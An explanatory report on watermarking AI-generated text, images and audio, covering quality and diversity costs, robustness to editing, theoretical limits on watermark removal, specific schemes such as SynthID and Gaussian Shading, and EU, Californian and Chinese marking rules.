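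The older Claude models allow a fairer comparison because people had already used them for months before Anthropic added the watermark. Anyone who saved the models' answers from those months could send the same prompts again and compare, as long as nothing else about the models has changed.

OpenAI's rollout makes testing even easier. The company adds the watermark to eligible ChatGPT text only in the European Union. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. For some models, developers anywhere can switch OpenAI's watermark on or off, so a researcher could send the same questions to the same model with the watermark on and then off. About 25,000 answers per setting would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 79%. Once OpenAI releases the code, researchers could repeat the test with many keys to find out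 whether a loss comes from the method or from the particular key used.

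## Can a watermark survive editing without costing quality?

A watermark can preserve a text's quality but become hard to detect once someone edits the text. 樊 reports that OpenAI found no practically meaningful drop in benchmark scores when its Astra model used textGrain. In 400-token passages, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in 92% of unedited texts. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced this to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%.

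People often run two claims together: that marking a text makes it worse, and that an editor can remove the mark without making the text worse. Either can be true without the other. The best-known impossibility results for watermarks concern removal, so they are no evidence that Claude or ChatGPT writes worse with a watermark. But the two claims are connected through robustness, because some ways of helping a watermark survive more editing also affect what the model writes. (A study for the European Commission (2026) uses "robustness" for a technique's maturity as well as its resilience to editing, but only resilience matters for this question.)

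### Why a few synonyms do so much damage

The textGrain detector recomputes each token's random numbers from the key and the preceding tokens. Replacing a word spoils the evidence from that word. It also spoils the evidence from the next few words, because the detector now computes the wrong numbers for them.

Suppose that the numbers depend on the *k* preceding tokens and that an editor replaces a share *s* of all tokens at random. A token still provides evidence only if the editor has changed neither it nor any of the *k* tokens before it. The share of such tokens is

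(1 − *s*)^(*k*+1)

At a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, a detection rate of 92% means the average marked text scores about 3.73. Multiplying 3.73 by the share of surviving evidence gives the average score after editing, and comparing that score with the threshold gives the predicted detection rates in the table.

| Preceding tokens used (*k*) | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
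|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 68% |
| 1 | 76% | 41% |
| 2 | 65% | 23% |
| 4 | 45% | 7% |
| OpenAI's results | 66% | 17% |

OpenAI's results are close to the prediction for two preceding tokens. They don't prove that textGrain uses two, since passages differ in how much evidence they contain and a word may consist of several tokens. But the calculation shows that the drop from 92% to 17% doesn't require a weakness specific to textGrain, because any scheme that computes its numbers from the preceding words would have a similar drop.

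More text can make up for evidence lost to editing. By the same calculation, replacing a quarter of the words leaves about 37% of the original signal. To detect 92% of texts edited this way, the detector would need roughly seven times as much text, or about 3,000 tokens. OpenAI warns, in a passage that Rijo quotes, that strong performance under ideal conditions "does not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use".

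### What robustness costs when the model writes

The table suggests that a watermark would survive editing better if its numbers depended on fewer preceding tokens. Zhao and colleagues give an extreme example in which an editor replaces every other token. A green list that depends on the preceding token then becomes useless, because no token survives together with the one before it. Their own scheme, Unigram, uses the same green list everywhere, so half of the signal would remain.

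Using fewer preceding tokens causes more key collisions, because the same random numbers apply in more places. SynthID-Text uses four, which makes collisions rarer, but the calculation above suggests that editing weakens its watermark more.

A provider can instead start with a stronger signal, so that more of it remains after editing. With a green list, this means a larger bonus, δ. Suppose δ = 1 and the watermark must survive edits that destroy half of the signal. In text with completely free choices, the watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 73%. To make up for the edits, the provider has to double the surplus over 50%, which means raising the share to 96% with a δ of about 3.2. The odds of choosing a wrong green token over a right red one then increase by a factor of 25 instead of 2.7. If the provider already uses δ = 2, doubling the surplus is impossible, because the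 share of green tokens would have to exceed 100%. With a distortion-free watermark, a stronger signal reduces diversity instead.

Redundancy is the remaining option, and it matters most for watermarks that carry a message. If editing flips each hidden bit with probability *e*, the most information that each bit can reliably carry is

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

Each hidden bit can reliably carry at most 0.53 bits of information when editing flips 10% of the hidden bits, and 0.19 bits when it flips 25%. A 24-bit user number would then need at least 45 hidden bits in the first case and 127 in the second. The forum post *Is Text Watermarking a lost cause?* starts from the smallest text that could hold a watermark and also concludes that robustness makes watermarks much less efficient. The extra bits don't have to distort the model's probabilities, but they use up its free choices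 between words. Once a short text has no free choices left, the provider can add redundancy only by changing those probabilities.

A watermark can sometimes be made more robust without reducing quality. *WaterMax* (2024) describes its scheme, which selects among ordinary drafts, as gaining robustness by using more computation. In the earlier example with ten chunks and a threshold of 3.09, the average text scores 3.3 with four drafts per chunk and 4.5 with eight. It would fall below the threshold after losing about 5% of its signal with four drafts, or 31% with eight.

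Existing schemes also leave some of the available entropy unused. *TTMark* (2026) proposes a distortion-free watermark that marks tokens in pairs, so it can use the uncertainty about both tokens. It reports significantly better detection and robustness on several models, including robustness to edits that preserve meaning. As long as such improvements are possible, a provider can make a watermark more robust without changing the average token probabilities.

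Another approach ties the watermark to meaning, which survives editing better than exact wording does. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) tested SynthID-Text against paraphrasing, synonym substitution, translation and inserting watermarked text into other text. It proposes SynGuard, which combines SynthID-Text's sampling with a meaning-based preference for certain tokens. SynGuard's watermark was easier to detect after editing than SynthID-Text's, especially when the edits changed the wording but kept the meaning. But a preference for certain tokens can distort the model's probabilities, as it does in SIR, the meaning-based scheme that Guo and colleagues tested.

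These options work best when the text allows many word choices (high entropy). *EntroBench*, by Qin, Tu and colleagues, compared eight watermarking methods on seven tasks at three levels of entropy, after tuning each method's settings, and found that current methods tend to perform inconsistently across these levels. A setting that keeps the watermark detectable after an essay is edited may leave no margin for edits to a technical answer.

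### Why no watermark can survive every edit

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if no editor with limited computing power can erase it without significantly lowering the text's quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of replaced words.

They define quality relative to the prompt, using a function *Q*(*x*, *y*) that grades response *y* to prompt *x* from 0 to 1. Removal succeeds if the edited response escapes detection and gets at least the same grade as the marked one. The edit can change the meaning, so if the prompt asks for an essay, an unmarked essay that makes a different argument still counts if it deserves the same grade.

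The theorem makes two assumptions about the editor:

1. The editor can judge quality, at least up to the level of the marked model's own responses.
2. The editor can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Enough of these changes in a row must be able to lead from any good response to any other.

Let α be the watermark's false positive rate and *p* the chance that a single small change preserves quality. Let *t* be the number of successful changes after which the result no longer depends on the starting text. Zhang and colleagues prove that an editor with these two abilities can remove any watermark with a probability of about

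(1 − α) / 2

after a number of attempted changes that is at most proportional to *t*/*p*. The factor of one half arises because they require the second assumption only for responses of at least median quality, so the guarantee covers only the better half of marked responses. If the assumption also holds for weaker responses, the probability approaches 1 − α. At a false positive rate of 1%, that is 99%.

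The proof works like shuffling cards. One brief shuffle leaves much of a deck's order intact, but after enough shuffles the order no longer depends on how the deck started. Similarly, after enough small changes, the text no longer depends on which marked text the editor started with. The editor also judges quality and chooses changes independently of the key. The final text is therefore unrelated to the key, and a detector can flag it no more often than it flags human-written text.

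A watermark detector with a low false positive rate leaves most of the equally good versions of a response unmarked. If a response contains twenty free choices between two equally good words, it has about a million equally good versions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector can flag only about 10,000 of them, averaged over keys. A detector that flagged more would also flag more human writing by mistake.

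If the theorem's assumptions hold, a provider can't get a strong watermark by lowering the quality of the marked text, because the editor only has to match that quality. The theorem holds even if the key is secret, the detector knows the prompt and the provider can change the model itself. It gives no reason to think that watermarks must reduce quality.

Weak watermarks can still help keep AI-generated text out of training data and make cheating less convenient, according to Zhang and colleagues. Xiang Li, textGrain's first author, told 樊 that the watermark works mainly against people who copy AI text without changing it.

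### When the two assumptions hold

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption with the rule of thumb that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A model good enough to write a response should also be able to grade it, so an editor could use the watermarked model itself to grade the edits. They expect the assumption to become easier to satisfy as models get better at grading text and learn to judge images and sound.

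The assumption is less convincing for specialised facts. Someone who asks for a medical summary may not be able to tell whether an edit has introduced an error, and the grader may miss it too. Rieff and colleagues found answers that reached the right conclusion through a flawed argument, and a grader that checked only the conclusion would have approved them. Such an editor can still remove the watermark, but can't be sure of preserving the text's quality.

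The second assumption fails when there is only one good answer. If a prompt asks for the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, any change makes the answer worse, but such an answer can't carry a watermark either. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that watermarking requires many good responses to choose from, and that the same variety helps an editor. The editor's changes don't have to succeed often, because the editor can discard the bad ones.

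It is harder to know whether small changes can connect all the good responses. Good essays on the causes of a war might fall into separate groups, with nothing coherent halfway between two opposing arguments. Small changes would then stay within one group, and the final text might still depend on the key. A watermark could in principle use the key to choose the argument rather than the wording. Rewording would not remove such a mark, but a thousand people who asked about the war would all get the same argument. That would reduce diversity much more than a thousand weather reports all using the word "grey".

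The theorem also leaves the size of *t* open. If it took billions of changes to make a text independent of its starting point, removal would be possible in theory but impractical for a student with an essay. Better tools reduce the number of attempts by making each change more likely to preserve quality. The SynthID-Text study similarly found that the watermark's vulnerability to translation depended on the quality of the machine translation.

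Zhang and colleagues give another reason to expect progress to favour editors. More capable models can satisfy more complicated requests. In principle, a request could include so many arbitrary conditions that only about one good response meets them all. A model that found this response would have no choices left in which to embed a watermark. The researchers present this only as a thought experiment, and the models of November 2023 were far too weak to carry it out.

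They also tested their idea on 200-token news texts by Llama-2-7B. Editing reduced the average *z*-score of the green-list watermark from 6.2 to 1.6 and that of Unigram from 8.2 to 1.5, both far below the usual threshold of 4. It also removed most of the signal of a distortion-free scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues. GPT-4 strongly preferred the original text 7 to 9 percentage points more often than it did the edited one, but these comparisons included only texts where removal had succeeded. The average *z*-scores stayed above zero, so the editing did not achieve the complete independence that the proof describes.

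Ordinary paraphrasing gives more mixed results. Zhang and colleagues note that it often leaves parts of the original wording intact or makes the text worse. It can still defeat deployed watermarks. The Next Web (2026) lists heavy paraphrasing among the reasons text that Claude helped write may show no mark.

### A limit on how many symbols can change

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact figure for how much of one kind of editing a watermark can withstand, without assuming that the editor can judge quality. The theorem on strong watermarks doesn't provide such a figure.

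They treat the marked output as a string of symbols from an alphabet of size *q*. The editor changes each symbol independently of the others. The detector must meet two requirements. It must almost never flag a string that somebody chose without knowing the key, and it must almost always flag a marked string after the editor has changed up to a given share of its symbols. Francati and colleagues prove that no detector can meet both requirements if this share exceeds

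1 − 1/*q*

In the proof, an editor replaces every symbol with a random one. Each new symbol matches the old one with probability 1/*q*, so on average a share of 1 − 1/*q* of the symbols changes. The result is a completely random string with no trace of the original. Under the second requirement, the detector must flag this string because it is an edited version of a marked one, but under the first it must not, because the string is indistinguishable from one that never had a mark.

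For bits, *q* is 2 and the limit is one half. If an editor replaces each bit of a 1,000-bit string with a coin toss, about 500 bits change and nothing remains to detect. Christ and Gunn's parity checks would then hold no more often than in unrelated text. Flipping all 1,000 bits would do less harm, since a detector could flip them back. The limit therefore applies to schemes guaranteed to survive every pattern of independent changes up to a given share.

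Accepting more false positives doesn't raise the limit. When the share of changes exceeds it, even a detector allowed to wrongly flag half of all random strings will miss about half of the altered watermarked ones. Francati and colleagues construct a code that works for any share below the limit, so the limit is exact for this type of editing.

The result does not set a general limit on how much rewriting a watermark can survive. With GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens as the alphabet, the limit is 99.999%, which rules out almost nothing. The random replacements in the proof would also turn an essay into gibberish, whereas a real editor wants to keep it readable. A watermark based on meaning might survive a careful rewording that changed more than half of the bits in the text's digital encoding, because those changes would be far from random.

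A watermark can also fail long before the limit. The proof doesn't cover inserted or deleted words, and an editor can coordinate changes instead of making them independently. With textGrain, replacing a quarter of the words defeated detection in most passages.

The limit matters most for schemes that hide a codeword in individual bits. Liu and Sakzad found that the model's own word choices can use up most of the allowance before anyone edits the text. An ordinary change to an image can use up the whole allowance without visible damage.

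### Watermarks designed to be unremovable

Removing a watermark can be provably difficult if the editor knows less. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, by Christ, Gunn and colleagues, studies models that anyone can download. The editor in this case tries to remove the watermark from the model itself, which is a different task from rewriting a single essay.

The scheme adds a random number to the logit of each token in the vocabulary. The numbers come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ε and stay the same at every position. As in GaussMark, they are part of the model's weights. To test a text, the detector adds up the numbers for the text's distinct tokens. Marked text scores higher because tokens with positive numbers appear more often.

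The proof assumes that the editor doesn't know in which direction the watermark moved the model. An editor who has seen the marked model can infer only that the original follows a normal distribution centred on it. Some such assumption is necessary, because an editor who knew enough about good text could train an unmarked model from scratch. Christ and colleagues cite the theorem by Zhang and colleagues as another reason to limit what the editor knows, so the two results don't contradict each other.

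The editor's ignorance of the watermark's direction helps the provider because the vocabulary is so large. With *n* tokens, the model can move in *n* independent directions, and the watermark moves it about ε√*n* along one particular combination of them. To remove the watermark, the editor has to move the model back along the same line, but only about 1/√*n* of a random move's length lies along that line. Christ and colleagues prove that the editor must therefore move the model a distance of at least about ε*n*/√(log *n*). For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is roughly 60 times as far as the watermark moved it, ignoring constant factors. A change that large should make the model write badly.

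Their experiments with OPT-6.7B, an older open model, had similar results. Mistral-7B Instruct graded the responses on a scale of 0 to 100 and gave unmarked text an average of about 60. To simulate removal, they added more random noise to the marked model. By the time the detection rate had fallen to 50%, the quality score had fallen to 0.

Random noise is a crude way to remove the watermark, and an editor who could judge quality might do less damage by discarding the most harmful changes. The proof covers only changes to the numbers that carry the watermark, although Christ and colleagues argue informally that changing the rest of the model wouldn't help. Some of the drop in detection came from the damage itself, because the altered models repeated themselves so much that many responses contained fewer than 20 distinct tokens, too few for the detector.

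The theoretical guarantee is also weak for texts of ordinary length. It says that the share of missed texts is at most exp(−ε⁴*T*), where *T* is the number of distinct tokens. With ε = 0.3, a text needs about 125 distinct tokens to lower this limit to 37%, and most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100. A larger ε improves the guarantee but changes the model's word choices more. At ε = 1, one of the settings in the removal test, the watermark typically changes the odds between two words by a factor of about four, and it favours the same words in every text.

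Christ and colleagues report that the watermarked models wrote about as well as the unmarked ones, based on average scores from 60 responses per setting. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone can produce a 7-point difference between two such averages, so the comparison could have missed a moderate loss of quality.

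## Is the tradeoff smaller for images and audio?

Readers can easily see a changed word in a sentence, but few people would notice a slightly changed colour value in a photograph. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, each giving the level of red, green or blue on a scale from 0 to 255. In most pictures, hundreds of thousands of these numbers could change by one level without anyone noticing. CD-quality sound has 44,100 measurements per second in each channel, and small changes to most of them are inaudible. A 200-token text, by contrast, offers only 200 choices of token, many of them nearly certain.

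Image generators also start with more randomness. A diffusion model begins with a block of random numbers, called noise, and turns it into a picture over several dozen steps, guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model, starts with 16,384 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the signs alone provide 16,384 bits of entropy, compared with 280 bits for a 200-token answer with 1.4 bits per token. The image model starts with this much randomness whatever the prompt, while a language model's next token is almost fixed after "2 + 2 =".

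A provider can use this extra room by altering the finished file or by choosing the starting noise with a key.

### Altering the finished file

Google adds its image watermark after the model has generated the image. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that detects it. Training minimises detection errors while keeping the visible difference between the original and the marked image below a limit. It also applies random edits, such as compression and resizing, to the marked images so that the decoder learns to detect the mark after such changes. A looser limit would allow a mark that survives editing better or carries more information.

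Gowal and colleagues call this approach "inherently lossy", but the loss is easy to measure because the original is available for comparison. The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared change in the numbers. If a watermark shifts every number by one level, the MSE is 1 and the PSNR is 48.1 decibels. A shift of two levels gives 42.1 and a shift of ten gives 28.1. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, show a heavily compressed image with a PSNR of 28.4 that is visibly blurred.

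PSNR does not depend on where the changes are. Shifting one 10-by-10-pixel square of a 512-by-512 image by 50 levels gives a PSNR of 48.3, slightly better than shifting every pixel by one level, but the square would stand out in a clear sky. In Gowal and colleagues' tests, two watermarks that scored well on such measures did poorly with human raters.

Those tests covered SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, and seven other watermarks. For each watermark, raters looked for flaws in 1,000 AI-generated images, giving 5,000 ratings with the watermark and 5,000 without. They saw one image at a time, as ordinary users would. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws. If the ratings were independent, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 2 percentage points, so the tests could have failed to detect flaws that a watermark added to one image in 50.

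Google's developers also compare marked and original images side by side, and want to be able to pick out the marked one no more than about 60% of the time. They would score 60% if they spotted the mark in one image in five and guessed on the rest. This test is stricter than ordinary viewing because the developers know what to look for, can zoom in, and deliberately choose difficult images. Logos, slow gradients, pixel art and black-and-white photographs are among the hardest because they have little detail to hide a mark. As with predictable text, the mark has to be either weaker or more noticeable, and Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving some of these images unmarked.

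A watermark can damage an image more visibly and still be less robust. StegaStamp, an older scheme, added the most flaws and survived every test with added visual noise, but its decoder detected only about 25% of its marks after spatial changes such as rotation. Across 30 kinds of edit, SynthID-O survived 99.98% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 90.6% for the next best scheme. Google ran this comparison of its own scheme against others, but the gap is large enough to suggest that older schemes reduced image quality unnecessarily.

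Altering finished files also leaves diversity intact, because the model generates the same range of pictures as before.

### Choosing the starting noise

If the key determines the starting noise instead, the marked picture is another picture the model could have produced, and there is no unmarked original to damage. To detect the mark, the provider runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then checks it for the pattern. Detection requires the model but not the prompt.

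The first such scheme, by Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, uses the Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a sum of waves of different widths and directions. The software replaces the values for the broadest waves with a fixed pattern inside a circle. Wen and colleagues tried three patterns:

- All zeros survive many edits, but depart severely from ordinary noise.
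- Random values look the most like ordinary noise, but the pattern no longer matches after a rotation.
- Concentric rings, each with one random value, survive rotation and depart only slightly from ordinary noise.

A regular pattern is easy to recognise after an edit, but its regularity also makes the noise less random. Even the pattern of random values is the same in every image made with the same key.

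### What "lossless" means for Gaussian Shading

Gaussian Shading preserves the distribution of the noise for a single image. The version that Yang, Zeng and colleagues recommend in *Gaussian Shading* (2024) marks an image in four steps.

1. It copies a 256-bit message 64 times, which gives one bit for each of the 16,384 positions in the noise.
2. It encrypts the copies with the key, so that the bits look like coin tosses.
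3. At each position, it draws a number from the positive half of the normal distribution if the bit is 1, and from the negative half if it is 0.
4. The diffusion model turns the resulting noise into a picture as usual.

Each half of the distribution comes up half the time, so the numbers follow the normal distribution. The detector recovers the signs, decrypts them and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. If 40% of the signs were wrong at random, the detector would still get about 95% of the message bits right.

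Yang and colleagues call the scheme "performance-lossless" because no efficient test can tell one marked image from one unmarked image without the key. They prove this by showing that such a test would break the encryption. Anyone could run a string of bits through the diffusion model and apply the test to the resulting image, which would distinguish encrypted bits from random ones.

This guarantee doesn't cover repeated use. If the provider keeps both the key and the message fixed, every image starts from noise with the same 16,384 signs, and only the sizes of the numbers vary. Any two of these blocks of noise have a correlation of 2/π, or about 0.64, instead of the usual zero. Gunn and colleagues show the effect with pictures of a rose breaking through a cube of ice, where the flower is always in the same place under Gaussian Shading.

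The remedy is to use fresh randomness for every image. *Towards A Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that this preserves the joint distribution of many images if the encryption uses a new number each time. But the detector must then work out which number the software used, which makes Gaussian Shading inefficient to deploy.

*Hidden in the Noise* (Arabi, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a large stock of secret noise blocks, and the detector compares the recovered noise with each of them. The probability that an unrelated block would pass for the right one is below 10⁻¹⁹, so even with a million blocks, the false positive rate would stay below 10⁻¹³. An image has enough room for this variety, whereas a text watermark with a million keys would need 3.8 times as much text as one with a single key. Searching still takes time, so Arabi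 and colleagues add a Fourier pattern that narrows the search, although the pattern makes the noise less ordinary.

### A new codeword for every image

Gunn and colleagues avoid the search by taking the signs from a pseudorandom code, with a new codeword for each image under the same key. The detector checks whether the recovered signs satisfy the code's hidden parity checks. They prove that the watermark is undetectable over any feasible number of images under one key, so "lossless" here covers variety across images as well as the quality of each one.

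The theorem applies to suitably large codes, but the tested version used smaller ones. In most of the experiments each parity check covered only three positions, so an observer could find one in about 270 million steps. Checks on seven positions would raise this to about 2 × 10²⁵ steps, but Gunn and colleagues preferred three because the watermark then survives more editing. They warn against using this version where secrecy is critical. The weakness matters less for quality, because an ordinary quality score is unlikely to depend on a relation among three of the starting numbers. When they trained a neural network on 15,000 images to recognise the watermark without the key, it did no better than guessing on new images, although it learned to recognise every other scheme they tried.

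Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian Shading++* that the proof doesn't strictly apply when a provider hides the same message in every image, because part of the code's input is then fixed. Their scheme uses the code to hide a random 32-bit seed in half of the noise, and the seed determines how the other half is encrypted. After about 77,000 images, there is an even chance that two share a seed, but one such pair would hardly reduce variety.

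### Measured quality and variety

Researchers usually compare these schemes by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A neural network converts each picture into a list of features, and the FID measures how far the features of one set of pictures are from those of a reference set. A lower FID is better. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The first two columns come from Gunn and colleagues, who used one key throughout, and the third comes from Yang and colleagues' 2025 paper.

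| Watermark | FID against photographs | FID against unmarked AI images | FID in the 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 63.5 | 25.2 |
| Tree-Ring | 77.3 | 68.7 | 25.4 |
| Gaussian Shading | 77.9 | 69.9 | 25.2 |
| Pseudorandom code | 76.6 | 63.7 | 25.2 |

The 2025 scores are lower partly because that test used sets of 5,000 images, and FID tends to fall as the number of images grows. The standard errors in the first two columns are at most 0.35, so only the pseudorandom code is indistinguishable from no watermark.

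Tests of Gaussian Shading have produced conflicting results. It also matched the unmarked model in the original 2024 test, but Gunn and colleagues found that the published code appeared to draw a new key for every image. That doesn't explain the 2025 result, because Yang and colleagues kept the encryption fixed. However, they may have given each image a different message, which would also have varied the signs.

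A change in FID doesn't always mean a loss of quality. In the 2024 test, RivaGAN, a watermark that alters the image file, lowered the score from 25.2 to 24.2, a highly significant difference. Taken at face value, that would mean the watermark improved the images.

Gunn and colleagues tested variety more directly. They generated 100 images for each of ten prompts and measured how different each pair looked, using a score called LPIPS. Images without a watermark and images with the pseudorandom code both averaged about 0.76. Gaussian Shading averaged 0.65, and Tree-Ring lost a little variety too. People often generate several pictures from one prompt and keep the best, so a scheme that puts the subject in the same place every time gives them less to choose from, even if each picture is good.

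### Why an invisible mark can be fragile

Watermarks that allow more variety are less robust. In the 2025 test, at a false positive rate of one in a million, the detector found Gaussian Shading in all of the blurred images, Gaussian Shading++ in 97.4%, and the pseudorandom code in 84.6%. A detector that is given the expected signs in advance can tolerate more errors than one that must first identify which codeword the software used.

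*T2SMark* (2025) proposes a compromise. Like Gaussian Shading++, it hides a new random key in part of the noise. In the positions that carry the mark, it also avoids numbers close to zero, because their signs flip most easily. This makes the mark more robust, while the positions that carry no bits stay random.

Francati and colleagues found that an ordinary image transformation could consistently erase the pseudorandom-code watermark while leaving the picture visually intact. It flipped about half of the recovered signs, which is the error limit for a binary code. Because an image can change in ways people don't notice, a provider can add a watermark invisibly and someone else can remove it the same way. Removing a watermark from text usually means changing words that a reader can see.

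### Watermarks in use

Google chose to alter finished files even though noise-based schemes can avoid any loss of quality. One encoder and one decoder work for all of its image models, while a noise-based scheme depends on a specific model and may need to run that model backward, which is slow, for every check. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run far more often than generators, as websites check what people upload. By October 2025, Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames.

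OpenAI added SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API in May 2026, and to supported audio in July. It had previously used an audio watermark in Voice Engine and visible marks on Sora videos. OpenAI's announcement includes no quality figures and doesn't specify the SynthID version, so Google's ratings of SynthID-O are only indirect evidence about OpenAI's images.

Those ratings are even weaker evidence for video and sound. Raters who see one still picture at a time can't notice flicker between frames, and a listener may hear a faint noise in a silent passage but miss it under loud music. Video and audio do have a practical advantage because the software can mark one part of a recording while the model generates the next, so the watermark need not add much delay.

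## What do marking laws require, and which requirements compete with quality?

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make the output detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

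The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that a later law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The rule exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. It doesn't mention watermarks or output quality.

### The Code of Practice

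The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, gives the practical details. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says that the Code imposes no obligations beyond those in the Act. Companies that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply. Other companies have to prove that their own measures are adequate, and the Commission warns that different national authorities will assess them individually. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories to the section for providers.

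The Code gives the Act's four requirements a more practical meaning:

- Marking is effective if people can get the result of a check and understand it.
- It is reliable if a detector can tell the system's output from other content, whatever the length or subject.
- It is robust if it survives both ordinary changes and deliberate attacks.
- It is interoperable if people can detect AI output regardless of which company's technique marked it.

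The Code sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false positive rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test their systems against their own.

Images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs need at least digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Providers may also keep logs or fingerprints of their output, but these are not enough on their own.

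For a chatbot's answer, the watermark is therefore the only compulsory method and the only one that can affect the wording. A provider may use another method instead, but must first prove to the authorities that the replacement meets all four requirements at least as well.

The Code doesn't specify a type of watermark, so both green-list and distortion-free schemes qualify if people can't perceive the mark. Signatories commit to seeking the best balance among the four requirements, which don't include output quality. Requiring the mark to be imperceptible gives readers some protection, but those who don't know the correct date wouldn't notice if watermarking introduced a wrong one. In practice, the rules leave quality to the providers, who have commercial reasons to protect it.

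Providers must also offer a free way to check for their marks. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run, but it may not charge regulators, journalists, researchers, schools or civil society groups. For free-form text, a provider may restrict the watermark detector to verified experts from such groups, because results for this kind of text are less reliable and could mislead the public. This exception lasts until better detectors become the norm. By 2 February 2027, providers must make their watermark detectors interoperable.

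### Does the 200-token threshold protect quality?

The Code doesn't require a watermark on texts shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. According to its glossary, the reason is reliability, since shorter texts often can't carry a detectable mark. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, gave a different reason in her reply to critics in the news outlet Euractiv, saying that quality suffers only in very short texts (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

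The theory supports the glossary for a distortion-free watermark, which preserves each token's probabilities whether the answer ends after 20 tokens or 2,000. A short text therefore loses no quality on average, but its watermark is harder to detect. If the evidence grows evenly with length and scores follow a normal distribution, OpenAI's 80% detection rate for 200-token passages would fall to about 47% at 100 tokens and 23% at 50.

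Bontcheva's explanation would be right for a provider that strengthened the mark to keep short texts detectable. With a green list, a 50-token text needs twice the surplus of green tokens, as a share of its length, to score as high as a 200-token text. Doubling the surplus takes the same increase in δ as keeping a text detectable after edits that destroy half of the signal, and it makes errors more likely in the same way. The Code exempts short texts, which gives providers one less reason to strengthen the mark.

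Token count is still a crude measure, because detectability depends on entropy. The first hundred prime numbers, separated by commas, take at least about 200 tokens, and the model has almost no choice in writing them. In the earlier example, where every choice is between a word with a 99% probability and one with 1%, Aaronson's detector would find the mark in only about 5% of 200-token texts at a false positive rate of 1%. A 100-token poem might carry more evidence of the mark than either.

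The Code doesn't require providers to strengthen the mark in such cases. They must watermark text over 200 tokens, but the Code allows the watermark to be less reliable than in a very long text. A provider can therefore apply a distortion-free scheme to a list of primes, which leaves the list unchanged and adds almost no detectable evidence. A rule that demanded a fixed detection rate for every text over 200 tokens would be much more harmful, because on exact text the provider could meet it only by changing the answers.

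### What the providers have done

Anthropic marks text from supported models wherever it offers Claude, including through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its text detector is in private preview. Regulators, journalists, researchers, educational organisations and similar groups can apply for access, as can some business customers that must check their own compliance. Anyone can use Anthropic's separate tool for reading signed metadata in files.

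OpenAI's narrower rollout of text watermarking covers ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, according to *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026). Developers anywhere can also opt in through the API, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). OpenAI is giving researchers access to its text detector first, whereas its tool for checking OpenAI's images and audio is already public.

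These choices determine which users get less diverse output. OpenAI's default affects only its European users, while Anthropic's affects everyone who uses a marked model. But a European newspaper that receives an article from Canada can check it for Claude's mark and probably not for ChatGPT's.

Google's SynthID covers images, video, audio and text (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). In October 2026, Google released its public detector for images and videos worldwide. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that the detector will also work with Apple's models "soon". If one detector covers several companies' models, users have fewer tools to try.

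Meta and Mistral have both signed the Code and published watermarking schemes, TextSeal2 and Keyrings. Publishing a scheme doesn't prove that a company's chatbot uses it, or uses it at the tested settings, so the good diversity results that Meta and Mistral report may not hold for the text their customers receive.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must place a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detection tool. The law doesn't cover text, the medium in which marking and quality are hardest to reconcile.

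China had taken steps to ban unmarked AI images by 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Generative AI and watermarking*. China's broader labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, also cover text. They require visible labels and information in the file's metadata, but only encourage watermarks. A visible label may annoy readers, but it doesn't change the model's choice of words. Only the European rules effectively require a pattern in the wording.

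### Requirements that conflict with each other

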